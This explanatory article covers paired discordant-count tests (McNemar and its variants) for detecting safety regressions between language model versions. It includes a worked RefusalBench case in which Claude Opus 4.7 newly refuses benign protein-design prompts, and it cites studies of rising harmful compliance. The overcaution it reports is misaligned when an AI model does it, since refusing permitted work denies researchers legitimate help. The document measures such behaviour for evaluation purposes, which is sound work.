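# Paired discordant-count tests for safety regressions between language model versions

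## How two model versions are compared on the same prompts

A paired discordant-count test is a statistical test that compares two things on the same pass-or-fail trials, using only the trials where their outcomes differ. The best known, McNemar's test, dates from 1947 and has long been used in medicine, where a pair is often one patient before and after a treatment. For language models, the pair is one prompt answered once by the old version and once by the new one. Developers replace their models every few months, and the test helps them decide whether a rise in unsafe answers is more than chance.

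Such rises do happen. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, put the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their four successors. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave harmful content on fewer than 3% of the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 19% to 20%. GPT-4o's rates of 4% to 7% gave way to 26% to 27% for GPT-5, while the Pixtral models improved. (The paper's own summary puts the overall rises at 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, which is hard to square with those rates, though the direction is the same.)

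Comparing two rates doesn't show what happened on each prompt. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, a study of ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, Sheng and Lu (2026) point out that a version with a better average can still fail on items its predecessor got right. Paired tests start by counting those items.

### Pass, fail and the two kinds of safety failure

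The tester fixes a list of test prompts, called a frozen prompt set, before running either version and gives the same prompts to both. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then labels each response as pass or fail.

The prompt determines which response counts as a failure. Harmful compliance is answering a request that the model should have refused, such as a request for help with a fraud. If the model refuses a request it should have answered, such as a question about how to recognise a fraud, the failure is over-refusal.

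Counting refusals is not enough to measure harmful compliance, because a model can avoid helping without refusing, for instance by giving a vague or harmless answer. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used a classifier that labels refusal and harm separately. A model with no assistant training did not refuse 43.7% of unsafe prompts (it refused 56.3%), but only 27.3% of its responses were harmful.

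The tester also has to decide, before seeing any results, whether partial answers count as failures. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of harmful requests, complied with 5.9% and partly complied with 10.9%. Its failure rate is about 17% if partial answers count as failures and about 6% if they don't.

Harmful compliance and over-refusal need separate tables, one for harmful prompts and one for benign prompts. A model that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate of zero, which is why *PsychoSafe* (2026) added XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts, to its evaluation. An update can also change one failure rate while barely affecting the other. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that over-refusal on one benchmark rose from 6.62% with Llama-2-7B to 8.61% with Llama-3.1-8B while harmful compliance stayed below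 0.12%, so a test with only harmful prompts would have missed the increase.

Recent Claude models changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 97.09% for Claude Mythos 5. Over-refusal fell from 0.03% to zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports rare over-refusal and a slightly lower harmless rate than its predecessor's. If one table merged the results for harmful and benign prompts, ten new harmful answers and ten newly answered benign questions would cancel out, and the update would look neutral.

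### The paired table

Each prompt in a table has one of four possible histories:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | both pass | b, the regression count |
| **Old version fails** | c, the fix count | both fail |

A prompt in the b or c cell, where one version passes and the other fails, is a discordant pair, or flip. The flip rate, (b + c)/N, is the share of all N prompts on which the outcome changed in either direction. The net change, (b − c)/N, is the new failure rate minus the old one, so a positive value means that the new version fails more often.

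The old version's failures are the prompts that both versions fail plus the c prompts that only the old one fails. The new version's failures are the same shared prompts plus the b prompts that only the new one fails. Subtracting the old total from the new one cancels the shared failures and leaves b − c. Prompts that both versions pass are in neither total.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example in which two methods attempt the same 20 problems. Both are right on 7 and both are wrong on 4. Only the newer method is right on 8, and only the older one is right on 1. The gain in accuracy is (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points. The 11 problems on which the methods agree don't affect the numerator.

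Notation varies between papers, so the same letter may stand for different cells. Denominators vary too. Sheng and Lu call a regression a "negative flip", and their negative flip rate divides b by the number of items the old version passed, not by N.

### Two tables with the same failure rates

Suppose a developer runs 500 harmful prompts on both versions of a model. The old version fails 20 of them (4%) and the new version 30 (6%). These invented figures fit very different tables. In table A the two versions share 18 failures:

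| Table A | New passes | New fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old passes** | 468 | b = 12 | 480 |
| **Old fails** | c = 2 | 18 | 20 |
| **Total** | 470 | 30 | 500 |

In table B they share none:

| Table B | New passes | New fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old passes** | 450 | b = 30 | 480 |
| **Old fails** | c = 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | 470 | 30 | 500 |

The net change is 10/500, or 2 percentage points, in both tables, but the flip rate is 2.8% in table A and 10% in table B. Readers can't recover that difference from the headline rates, which show only that b exceeds c by 10. The fix count could be any whole number from 0 to 20.

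Table A is much stronger evidence of a regression than table B. In table A, outcomes changed on 14 prompts, 12 of them for the worse. In table B, they changed on 50 prompts, 30 for the worse and 20 for the better. An update that changes which prompts fail without making the model less safe could easily produce a split like 30 to 20, but it would seldom produce one as lopsided as 12 to 2.

The remaining prompts cannot change this. Suppose both versions had failed 100 of the 468 prompts that they both pass in table A. Their failure rates would rise to 24% and 26%, but the difference would still be 2 points, and b and c would still be 12 and 2. Adding easy prompts that both versions pass increases N, so the net change shrinks as a percentage, but the counts of regressions and fixes stay the same.

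### Testing terms and the release decision

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger population of prompts. It notes that without this assumption, the gap between the versions on these particular prompts is a fixed quantity and no test is necessary. If the developer cares only about these 500 prompts, it is enough to know that the new version failed ten more of them. The test becomes useful when the 500 prompts represent the many similar requests that users will send.

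The null hypothesis is that the update has not changed how often the model fails on requests of this kind. If it holds, a flip is as likely to be a fix as a regression, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. McNemar's test is one way to calculate it from b and c. A fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 14 tosses about 0.6% of the time, and 30 or more in 50 tosses about 10% of the time. These are the p-values for tables A and B when the developer is looking only for regressions. Neither figure is the probability that the update is harmless, because a p-value is calculated by assuming that nothing has changed.

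The developer picks a p-value threshold in advance, commonly 0.05, and holds back any release whose p-value falls below it. Under that rule, the developer would hold back the release given the results in table A but not those in table B.

Such a rule can hold back a harmless update or let a regression through. Its false alarm rate is the probability of holding back an update that has not made the model worse. With a threshold of 0.05, this is at most about 5%, so a developer who tests twenty harmless updates can expect to delay at most about one of them. Power is the probability that the test detects a regression of a given size. If a test has 80% power against a rise of 2 percentage points, one in five updates with a rise that large will still get through. Lowering the threshold reduces both false alarms and power. Using more prompts of the same kind at the same threshold increases power.

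A comparison can lack power even with a large prompt set. Kotawala checked public leaderboards against a target of 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark of 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models fell short of that target. Safety sets are often far smaller. XSTest has 450 prompts, and Ford and colleagues used 726.

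OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did somewhat worse than its predecessor on hateful image-and-text requests but that the regression is "not statistically significant". On its own, that result is equally consistent with an update that did no damage and a real regression that the test had little power to detect. The same is true of table B, so a careful developer would read the 30 newly failed responses before releasing the new version.

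A one-sided test for regressions counts only results in which the new version looks worse, while a two-sided test counts equally lopsided results in either direction. If each flip is equally likely to be a regression or a fix, the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided one. For 9 regressions and 2 fixes, the one-sided value is about 3.3% and the two-sided value about 6.5%, so a 5% threshold would block the release under the one-sided test but not under the two-sided test. A one-sided test suits a developer who only needs to decide whether to block an update, while a two-sided test suits one who would also announce an improvement. Either is defensible if the developer chooses before the run. Switching to the one-sided test after seeing that the new version looks worse doubles the false alarm rate.

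### What has to stay fixed

A flip is evidence about the update only if nothing but the model version changed between the two runs.

The way the tester chose the prompts also affects the comparison. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and its fixed set of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) came from attackers aimed at earlier models. The company says that low scores for those earlier models are therefore expected. Such a set is useful for checking whether old faults are gone, but poor for finding new ones. If the set contains only prompts that the old version failed, b = 0 whatever the update did, because there are no prompts that the old version passed and the new one could fail.

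The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message, can hide or expose a regression. With no system prompt, Anthropic measured a harmless response rate of 96.94% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1. On the company's chat site, where each model runs with a system prompt, the rates were 99.54% and 99.53%. Both comparisons are legitimate, since some customers use the model without a system prompt. If one version ran with a system prompt and the other without, the difference in their rates would mostly reflect the prompt's effect.

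Decoding settings govern how a model picks each word. The most important is temperature, which sets how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* ran one unchanged model on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and the label changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. Two single runs would produce a lower figure, since each prompt here had 20 chances to change, but these changes happened without any update. Sheng and Lu set the temperature to zero for both versions, so that each always picks its most probable next word. The wording may still vary at that setting. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) repeated each prompt five times at temperature zero and found that 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in wording, although the safety label, which is all a paired table uses, never changed.

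The same judge, with the same instructions, must score both versions. When *The Instability of Safety* replaced one judge model with another, the share of unstable prompts went from 32% to 27.3%. Even a fixed judge makes mistakes, so some flips are labelling errors rather than changes in behaviour. The old version must also be retested alongside the new one, instead of relying on its published scores. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, and Anthropic notes that its figures for older models shift with routine updates to the evaluations.

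Running both versions on the same prompts requires the old version to still be available and unchanged, which an outsider may be unable to confirm. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 developers and hosting companies. None fully connected the model in a published safety evaluation to the system that users reach, which may include moderation filters, routing rules and unannounced updates. An outside tester should at least record the version identifiers, where the provider exposes them, and run both versions close together in time.

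Every prompt also needs a label from both versions. If one run times out on a prompt, the other version's label cannot go into the table. Sheng and Lu exclude answers that hit the length limit, because a truncated answer would otherwise count as wrong. This exclusion can hide a regression when the update itself causes the cut-offs. If the new version writes longer answers to dangerous questions, the dropped prompts may be the ones on which it got worse. A tester should therefore report how many pairs were dropped and which version's answers were missing or cut off.

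## Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on 141 biology prompts: McNemar's test

A comparison of three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, published in May 2026, includes the discordant counts that McNemar's test needs. It comes from *RefusalBench*, a benchmark that measures how often models refuse requests for help with biological research. (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, had already used the name for an unrelated test of whether models decline to answer from flawed documents.)

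### The benchmark and its counts

The benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in a group describe the same task and differ only in the biological target, which is benign, borderline or dual-use. Work on a dual-use target could serve both medicine and weapons. The benign prompts involve well-established proteins and published methods, so refusing one is over-refusal. There are eight kinds of task, all related to protein design, including predicting a protein's structure, designing a binder (a protein that attaches to a chosen target) and writing analysis scripts.

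The team froze the prompts and specified its statistical tests before running any model. It then sent each prompt to each model five times at temperature 0.7, with the same system prompt. Three judge models, none from the maker of the model under review, rated every response on a five-step scale from full compliance to no usable answer, and the team used the most common label. All three judges disagreed on only 2% of responses, nearly always about the type of refusal. If a provider's filter blocked a response, the team recorded a refusal without using the judges.

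The published description defines refusals as direct refusals and unusable responses in one passage, but as direct and indirect refusals in another. In an indirect refusal, the model deflects the request or answers a narrower one. The choice of definition could change the counts for models that often deflect. It probably matters little for Claude, because filters accounted for the great majority of refusals in a follow-up run with two Claude models.

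Five runs of 141 prompts give 705 responses per version. A few requests timed out, which left the team with 703 runs it could match across all three Opus versions. It paired each run of a prompt on one version with the same-numbered run of that prompt on the next version. Opus 4.7 refused on 112 runs where Opus 4.6 had not, and the reverse happened once. Opus 4.6 refused on 3 runs where Opus 4.5 had not, and the reverse happened 3 times.

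Let b be the number of new refusals and c the number of reversals. For benign prompts, b counts over-refusal regressions and c counts fixes. For dual-use prompts, the benchmark treats refusal as the right response, so a new refusal would be a fix.

Anthropic has since replaced these models with Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The counts are still useful for learning the test, because they include a very lopsided split, an exact tie and repeated runs of the same prompt.

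### Deriving the statistic

The null hypothesis of McNemar's test is that both versions have the same failure rate. Let p₁ be the probability that only the new version fails a randomly drawn prompt, and p₂ the probability that only the old version fails it. Prompts that both versions fail add equally to both rates, so the rates are equal exactly when p₁ = p₂. If a prompt has flipped, meaning that exactly one version fails it, the probability that the flip is a regression is p₁/(p₁ + p₂), which is 1/2 under the null hypothesis.

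The test treats the total number of flips, n = b + c, as fixed. If the flips are independent, b has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, which is the binomial distribution with probability 1/2. Each toss has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4, so b has a mean of n/2, a variance of n/4, and a standard deviation of √n/2.

The next step is to measure how far b lies from its mean, in standard deviations:

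z = (b − n/2) / (√n/2) = (2b − n)/√n = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The last equality holds because n is b + c, so 2b − n is b − c. When n is large, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Squaring it gives McNemar's statistic:

z² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

The square of a standard normal variable follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 (1.96 squared) 5% of the time. A two-sided test at the 5% threshold therefore rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic is above 3.84. Squaring removes the sign, so discordant counts of 112 against 1 and 1 against 112 give the same value. A one-sided test for regressions uses z itself and, at the same threshold, rejects when z is above 1.645.

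*Biostatistics*, a guide to two-by-two tables, applies the formula to 156 patients who had surgery for a narrowed spinal canal. After the operation, 37 patients had gained the ability to walk more than 500 metres and 20 had lost it. The statistic is (37 − 20)²/(37 + 20) = 289/57 = 5.07, with a p-value of 0.024.

Because the denominator is the number of flips, the difference between b and c must exceed about twice the square root of that number to be significant in a two-sided test at 5%. With 100 flips, a split of 60 to 40 is just enough, since 20²/100 = 4.

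For Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the calculation is:

(112 − 1)²/(112 + 1) = 12,321/113 = 109.0

The z is 10.4, and the p-value is less than 10⁻²⁴. This p-value depends on treating the 113 flips as independent, which they are not.

### The continuity correction

RefusalBench reports 107.08 instead of 109.0 because it uses the continuity correction, which Edwards proposed in 1948 to bring the normal approximation closer to the exact binomial probabilities.

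The number of heads is always a whole number, whereas the normal curve is continuous. To approximate the probability of 30 or more heads, it is better to take the area under the curve from 29.5 upward than from 30, because the whole number 30 stands for the interval from 29.5 to 30.5. Moving b half a step toward its mean reduces b − c by 1, so the corrected statistic is:

(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

The invented table B, with 30 regressions and 20 fixes, shows the effect. Its exact one-sided p-value is 10.1%. Without the correction, z is 10/√50, or 1.41, and the normal curve gives a one-sided p-value of 7.9%. With the correction, z is 9/√50, or 1.27, and the p-value is 10.2%, almost the same as the exact value.

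For the Opus update, the corrected statistic is (111 − 1)²/113 = 12,100/113 = 107.08, which matches the published value. The formula printed in the benchmark's supplement omits the correction and gives 109.0, but the difference doesn't matter in practice when the counts are this lopsided.

It does matter for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Their counts are 3 and 3, so there is no difference in either direction, yet the team reports a statistic of 0.17 and a p-value of 0.683. Those numbers come from applying the correction to a difference of zero:

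(|3 − 3| − 1)²/(3 + 3) = (−1)²/6 = 0.17

Subtracting 1 from zero gives −1, which squares to 1. The correction should move the observed result toward an even split. This result was already even, so the formula moved it past the centre and counted the overshoot as a difference.

The correct p-value is 1, because every possible result is at least as lopsided as a tie. The printed 0.683 approximates the probability of getting any split other than 3 to 3 in six tosses of a fair coin, which is 44/64, or 0.688. The formula has in effect left out the observed result.

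Neither 0.683 nor 1 is near 0.05, so the conclusion is the same either way. The error is larger with fewer flips. For example, a tie of 1 to 1 would get a p-value of 0.48. Setting the corrected difference to zero whenever b equals c fixes this. Six flips are also too few for the normal approximation to be reliable. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the version of the test that uses this approximation with exact and mid-p versions, which use the binomial distribution directly.

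### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Five runs of one prompt contain less information than single runs of five prompts. If an update makes a model refuse a request for a binder design, it will probably refuse on all five runs. The 703 matched runs then record one change five times, and McNemar's formula counts it as five independent pieces of evidence.

If one prompt flips from answered to refused on all five runs and nothing else changes, the formula gives (5 − 0)²/5 = 5. This is above 3.84, so a single prompt would be enough to produce a statistically significant change in the model.

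Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 evidently each refused some prompts almost every time and answered the others almost every time, even though a temperature of 0.7 allows the wording to vary. Each version refused about a third of benign runs. If each benign run had independently had a one-in-three chance of refusal, the two versions would have disagreed on about 100 of them, but they disagreed on 6 runs in the entire benchmark.

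Matching runs by number is also a problem, because run 1 on the old version has no more connection with run 1 on the new version than with run 4. Suppose both versions refuse a prompt on two runs out of five. If the old version refuses on runs 1 and 2 and the new one on runs 4 and 5, the matched runs show two new refusals and two reversals. If both refuse on runs 1 and 2, the matched runs show neither. The versions refuse equally often in both cases, but b + c, the denominator of McNemar's statistic, is 4 in the first and 0 in the second. The 3 new refusals and 3 reversals between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may be due only to how the runs were matched.

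One solution is to reduce the five runs of each prompt to a single label by majority vote. The team also did this, and found 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 refused and Opus 4.6 did not, and none that changed the other way. No prompt changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. McNemar's statistic for 23 against 0 is 23²/23 = 23, about a fifth of the run-level figure. This is still very strong evidence, because if changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability that all 23 would be toward refusal is one in 8.4 million.

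However, majority voting discards information. A prompt that goes from two refusals in five to three counts as a full flip, while one that goes from no refusals to two doesn't count. This is a serious weakness in tests for harmful compliance, where even occasional failures matter. If a model gives dangerous help on 10% of runs before an update and 30% after, the updated model will still pass by majority vote about 84% of the time. A tester who cares about rare failures could instead count a prompt as failed if any run fails, as long as they set that rule before seeing the results.

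Another solution keeps all the runs but treats the prompt as the unit of evidence. For each prompt, let d be the number of new refusals minus the number of reversals across its five runs. It ranges from −5 to 5 and is the same however the runs are matched, because it is simply the new version's number of refusals minus the old version's. The test statistic is:

z = Σd/√(Σd²)

The sums run over all prompts. If the update has made no difference on average, each d has an expected value of zero, so d² estimates its variance. If prompts are also independent of each other, the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances, so √(Σd²) estimates the standard deviation of Σd. Runs of the same prompt do not need to be independent.

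With one run per prompt, every d is 1, −1 or 0. Then Σd is b − c, Σd² is b + c, and the formula becomes McNemar's. For the single prompt that flipped on all five runs, the squared statistic is 5²/25 = 1, which is far from significant, instead of 5.

This is a special case of a test that Durkalski and colleagues proposed in 2003 for clustered pairs, meaning pairs that come in related groups. Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, used it to check whether relatives could answer questions on behalf of patients with a rapidly fatal cancer. They had only 33 pairs of patient and relative, but each pair answered dozens of yes-or-no questions. They point out that the ordinary McNemar test would underestimate the standard error, because answers from the same pair are not independent. The version they print is:

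χ² = (Σ(b_k − c_k)/n_k)² / Σ((b_k − c_k)/n_k)²

In their study, k identifies a pair of patient and relative, b_k and c_k count the pair's two kinds of disagreement, and n_k is its number of usable answers. For a benchmark, k identifies a prompt and n_k is its number of usable runs. When every prompt has the same number of runs, n_k cancels and leaves (Σd)²/Σd², the square of the z above. When some runs time out, dividing by n_k gives a prompt with four valid runs the same weight as one with five.

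For Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Σd is 112 − 1 = 111. The published tables do not list d for each prompt, but the totals limit how large Σd² can be. Each d is at most 5 in size, and the sizes add up to at most 113, so Σd² is at most 5 × 113 = 565 and the squared statistic is at least 111²/565 = 21.8. Refusals hardly varied from run to run, so nearly all the new ones must fall on the 23 prompts that changed by majority vote, at almost five each. If the 111 net refusals were spread evenly over those 23 prompts, the squared statistic would be exactly 23. The actual value is therefore close to 23, compared with 109 when the runs are counted as independent.

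The corresponding z is about 4.8 and the two-sided p-value is around two in a million, so the regression remains clearly significant after the correction. A weaker regression might not. If the runs were as repetitive as these, a run-level statistic of 10, well above the 3.84 threshold, would fall to about 2 at the prompt level. Extra runs help establish how often a model refuses a given prompt, but if they nearly always agree, only more prompts will add much evidence about the update.

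Prompts may also be related to one another. The 23 flips include 8 binder designs, and one change in how Anthropic handles binder design could explain all 8. The result is much weaker if each of the eight kinds of task is treated as the unit. The new refusals fall into seven of these kinds, with counts of 8, 5, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the squared statistic is 23²/111 = 4.8 (p ≈ 0.03). The normal approximation behind this p-value is rough with so few groups, but the drop in the statistic from 23 to 4.8 does not depend on it.

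The right unit depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. The prompt is a reasonable choice for generalising to further requests of the same eight kinds, but the benchmark provides only eight examples for generalising to other kinds of biological work. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a 2026 comparison of five language models on 100 orthodontic questions, likewise clusters responses by question in comparisons that pool several models.

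### Which prompts changed

A large statistic shows that refusals increased, but not whether the increase made the model safer. That depends on which prompts changed.

| Risk tier | Refused by Opus 4.6 | Refused by Opus 4.7 | Newly refused prompts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 33.3% | 76.6% | 21 | 0 |
| Borderline | 91.5% | 96.2% | 2 | 0 |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are shares of runs, and the last two columns count prompts by majority vote.

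Of the 23 newly refused prompts, 21 were benign and 2 were borderline. The benchmark's discussion at one point describes all 23 as benign, but this contradicts its own breakdown. The benign prompts included the 8 binder designs, 5 designs of entirely new proteins, and 3 sequence designs. Both borderline prompts asked for analysis scripts.

For over-refusal, b is 21 and c is 0 among 47 benign prompts, a net change of 45 percentage points, and McNemar's statistic is 21. For harmful compliance on the dual-use prompts, b and c are both 0. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use run, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on it. Both versions also refused all 75 runs of a separate set of 15 prompts that the team wrote to be plainly harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. In this test, Opus 4.7 over-refused more than Opus 4.6, with no measurable gain in refusing dangerous requests.

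The team pooled all three tiers in one test. Pooling can make two kinds of deterioration cancel out, but it didn't here because the dual-use prompts produced no flips.

To measure both tiers at once, the team used Youden's J, a statistic from medical diagnosis, calculated here as the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign prompt would score 1, and a model that refused everything would score 0. Both models refused every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.7 refused more benign ones, so the score fell from 1 − 0.333 = 0.667 for Opus 4.6 to 1 − 0.766 = 0.234 for Opus 4.7. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, which could easily have been mistaken for greater caution.

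The dual-use prompts are less clear-cut than the score implies, because they describe legitimate research on dangerous targets. Some biologists would also consider it overcautious for a model to refuse all of them. No test based on flips can resolve this disagreement about the labels.

The counts also do not show which part of Anthropic's system changed. Nearly all the Claude refusals (2,218 of 2,223) cited safety policy, which suggests a filter working alongside the model. The team tested all the Opus versions in the same snapshot, so one filter applied identically to all of them could not explain the difference, but Anthropic may attach different filters to different models. A developer trying to fix the problem would need to know the source of the refusals to decide whether to retrain the model or adjust the filter.

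The over-refusal rate also depended on the system prompt. In a smaller test with 12 of the benign prompts, Opus 4.7 refused in 83% of runs without a system prompt and 92% with the benchmark's usual one. When the system prompt described the user as a qualified researcher doing approved work, the model refused in every run.

Other evidence suggests that over-refusal in biology also occurs with other prompts and other developers' models. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a separate set of 61 routine research tasks and 46 constructed threats. When the tester simply asked for the work, models refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the threats.

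Later Claude releases partly reversed the change. On the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, Opus 4.8, tested on May 29, 2026, refused 57% of benign runs and still refused every dual-use run. By then, the team had replaced two of the three original judges because they were no longer available, so flips between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could partly reflect the new judges. For a clean paired test, the new judges would also need to label the stored Opus 4.7 responses. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but it measured this on its own general set of benign requests, so the result is weak evidence about refusals in protein design.

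Biology filters can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut biology-related "fallbacks" by about 85%. In a fallback, the system passes a query to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Queries about molecular design, virology and toxicology still go to Opus 5, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Most of the 141 prompts involve something close to molecular design. A tester who ran them on Fable 5 before and after August could therefore find flips even though the version name had not changed. The tester would also have to decide in advance whether an answer from the fallback model counts as a pass.

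## Two small medical tables: exact, asymptotic and mid-p values

With 112 new refusals against 1 reversal, any reasonable version of McNemar's test gives the same answer. Safety comparisons often produce far fewer flips, and then the choice of version can determine whether a result is significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares five versions on two medical datasets small enough to check by hand.

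The first dataset covers 21 children who had a stem cell transplant. Doctors tested them before and after for over-reactive airways, a sign of lung complications. Two children had the condition before the transplant and eight had it afterwards, with one child in both groups. That leaves b = 7 children who had it only afterwards and c = 1 who had it only before. The same table would arise if a new model version failed 8 of 21 prompts and the old one failed 2, with one shared failure.

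The second dataset covers 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, before and after a further course of treatment. The number in complete remission rose from 65 to 75 because 16 patients entered it and 6 left it.

### Five p-values for 7 to 1

The asymptotic test, which uses the normal approximation, gives a statistic of (7 − 1)²/8 = 4.5 and a p-value of 0.034. The continuity correction lowers the statistic to 5²/8 = 3.125 and raises the p-value to 0.077, so the result is significant at the 5% level only without the correction.

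The exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible sequences of coin tosses. Eight tosses have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sequences, of which 8 contain exactly seven heads and 1 contains eight. The one-sided p-value is the probability of seven or more heads, 9/256 = 0.035. Doubling it gives the two-sided value, 18/256 = 0.070.

Statisticians sometimes define a two-sided p-value in other ways, for example by adding the probabilities of all outcomes no more probable than the observed one. Fay (2020), in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, proves that the usual definitions all give the same exact two-sided p-value for McNemar's test, because the distribution of heads for a fair coin is symmetric.

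The mid-p value counts only half the probability of the observed result. Seven heads has a probability of 8/256, so the one-sided mid-p value is 9/256 − 4/256 = 5/256, or 0.020, and the two-sided value is 10/256 = 0.039. In general, with n flips:

two-sided mid-p = two-sided exact p − C(n, b)/2ⁿ

Here C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose which b of the n flips are regressions. If b equals c, the mid-p value is instead 1 minus half of C(n, b)/2ⁿ, so the 3-to-3 tie between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 has a mid-p value of 0.84.

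*Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson, 2015) justifies the halving by starting from the randomised p-value, which counts a random fraction of the observed result's probability. The randomised p-value produces false alarms at exactly the chosen rate, but two testers with identical counts could reach opposite conclusions, and even an early proponent expected most people to find that repugnant. The mid-p value replaces the random fraction with its average, one half.

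All these calculations take the 8 flips as given, but doctors who repeated the study would probably see a different number. The exact unconditional test, which Suissa and Shuster proposed in 1991, allows for that variation. The tester finds every possible table of 21 pairs with a z at least as large as the observed 2.12. The total probability of those tables depends on the unknown flip rate, so the tester calculates it for every possible rate and takes the largest result. Doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.035.

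This is half the ordinary exact value because 8 is an unfavourable number of flips. The probability of a z of 2.12 or more in one direction is 3.5% with exactly 8 flips, but only 0.8% with 7, 2.0% with 9 and 1.1% with 10. Averaged over the numbers of flips that could occur, the probability is at most about 1.8%, whatever the flip rate. The test takes much more computing than the others, and it uses the total number of pairs, so adding prompts that never flip can change its p-value slightly.

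| Two-sided test | 7 to 1 | 16 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Asymptotic with continuity correction | 0.077 | 0.055 |
| Exact | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| Mid-p | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| Exact unconditional | 0.035 | 0.034 |

In both datasets, the exact and continuity-corrected values are above 0.05 and the other three are below it. The second dataset has 161 patients, so the values can fall on both sides of 0.05 even with many pairs.

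For the invented table A, with 12 regressions and 2 fixes, the choice of test matters less, because a developer would hold back the release under any of them. Fourteen coin tosses have 16,384 possible sequences, and 1 + 14 + 91 = 106 of them contain two tails or fewer. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 212/16,384 = 0.013, and the mid-p value is (212 − 91)/16,384 = 0.007. The asymptotic test gives 0.008, or 0.016 with the continuity correction.

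### Why the exact test is conservative

A test is conservative if its real false alarm rate is below the threshold that the tester chose. The exact test has this property because b is a whole number, so only a few p-values are possible. With 8 flips, the two-sided values are:

| Split | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 6 to 2 | 0.289 | 0.180 |
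| 5 to 3 | 0.727 | 0.508 |
| 4 to 4 | 1 | 0.863 |

No split of the eight discordant pairs has an exact p-value between 0.008 and 0.070. A developer who sets the threshold at 5% will therefore reject the null hypothesis only for an 8-to-0 split, in either direction. A harmless update produces such a split 0.8% of the time, which is less than a sixth of the false-alarm rate the developer accepted, so the test misses more regressions than it would at the full 5%.

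The steps between possible p-values shrink slowly as the number of flips grows. With 100 flips, a 60-to-40 split has an exact p-value of 0.057. The exact test reaches significance at the 5% level only at 61 to 39 or beyond, which gives it a false alarm rate of 3.5%.

For some numbers of flips, the mid-p test raises false alarms more often than its 5% threshold implies. With 8 flips, it also rejects a 7-to-1 split, so a harmless update has a 7.0% chance of triggering an alarm. The chance is 1.6% with 7 flips and 3.9% with 9. A tester doesn't know the number of flips in advance, so these rates partly average out. The mid-p test's general guarantee is weaker than the exact test's. Its false alarm rate is guaranteed only to be at most twice the threshold, or 10% for a threshold of 5%.

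### The fewest flips that can be significant

The most lopsided result possible is for every flip to go the same way. If n flips are all regressions, the exact one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ. Four such flips give 6.25% and five give 3.1%, so a one-sided exact test at the 5% threshold needs at least five. A two-sided test needs six, because doubling takes five flips back to 6.25%. The other versions need different numbers:

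| Test | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 3 | 4 |
| Mid-p | 4 | 5 |
| Exact | 5 | 6 |
| Asymptotic with continuity correction | 5 | 6 |

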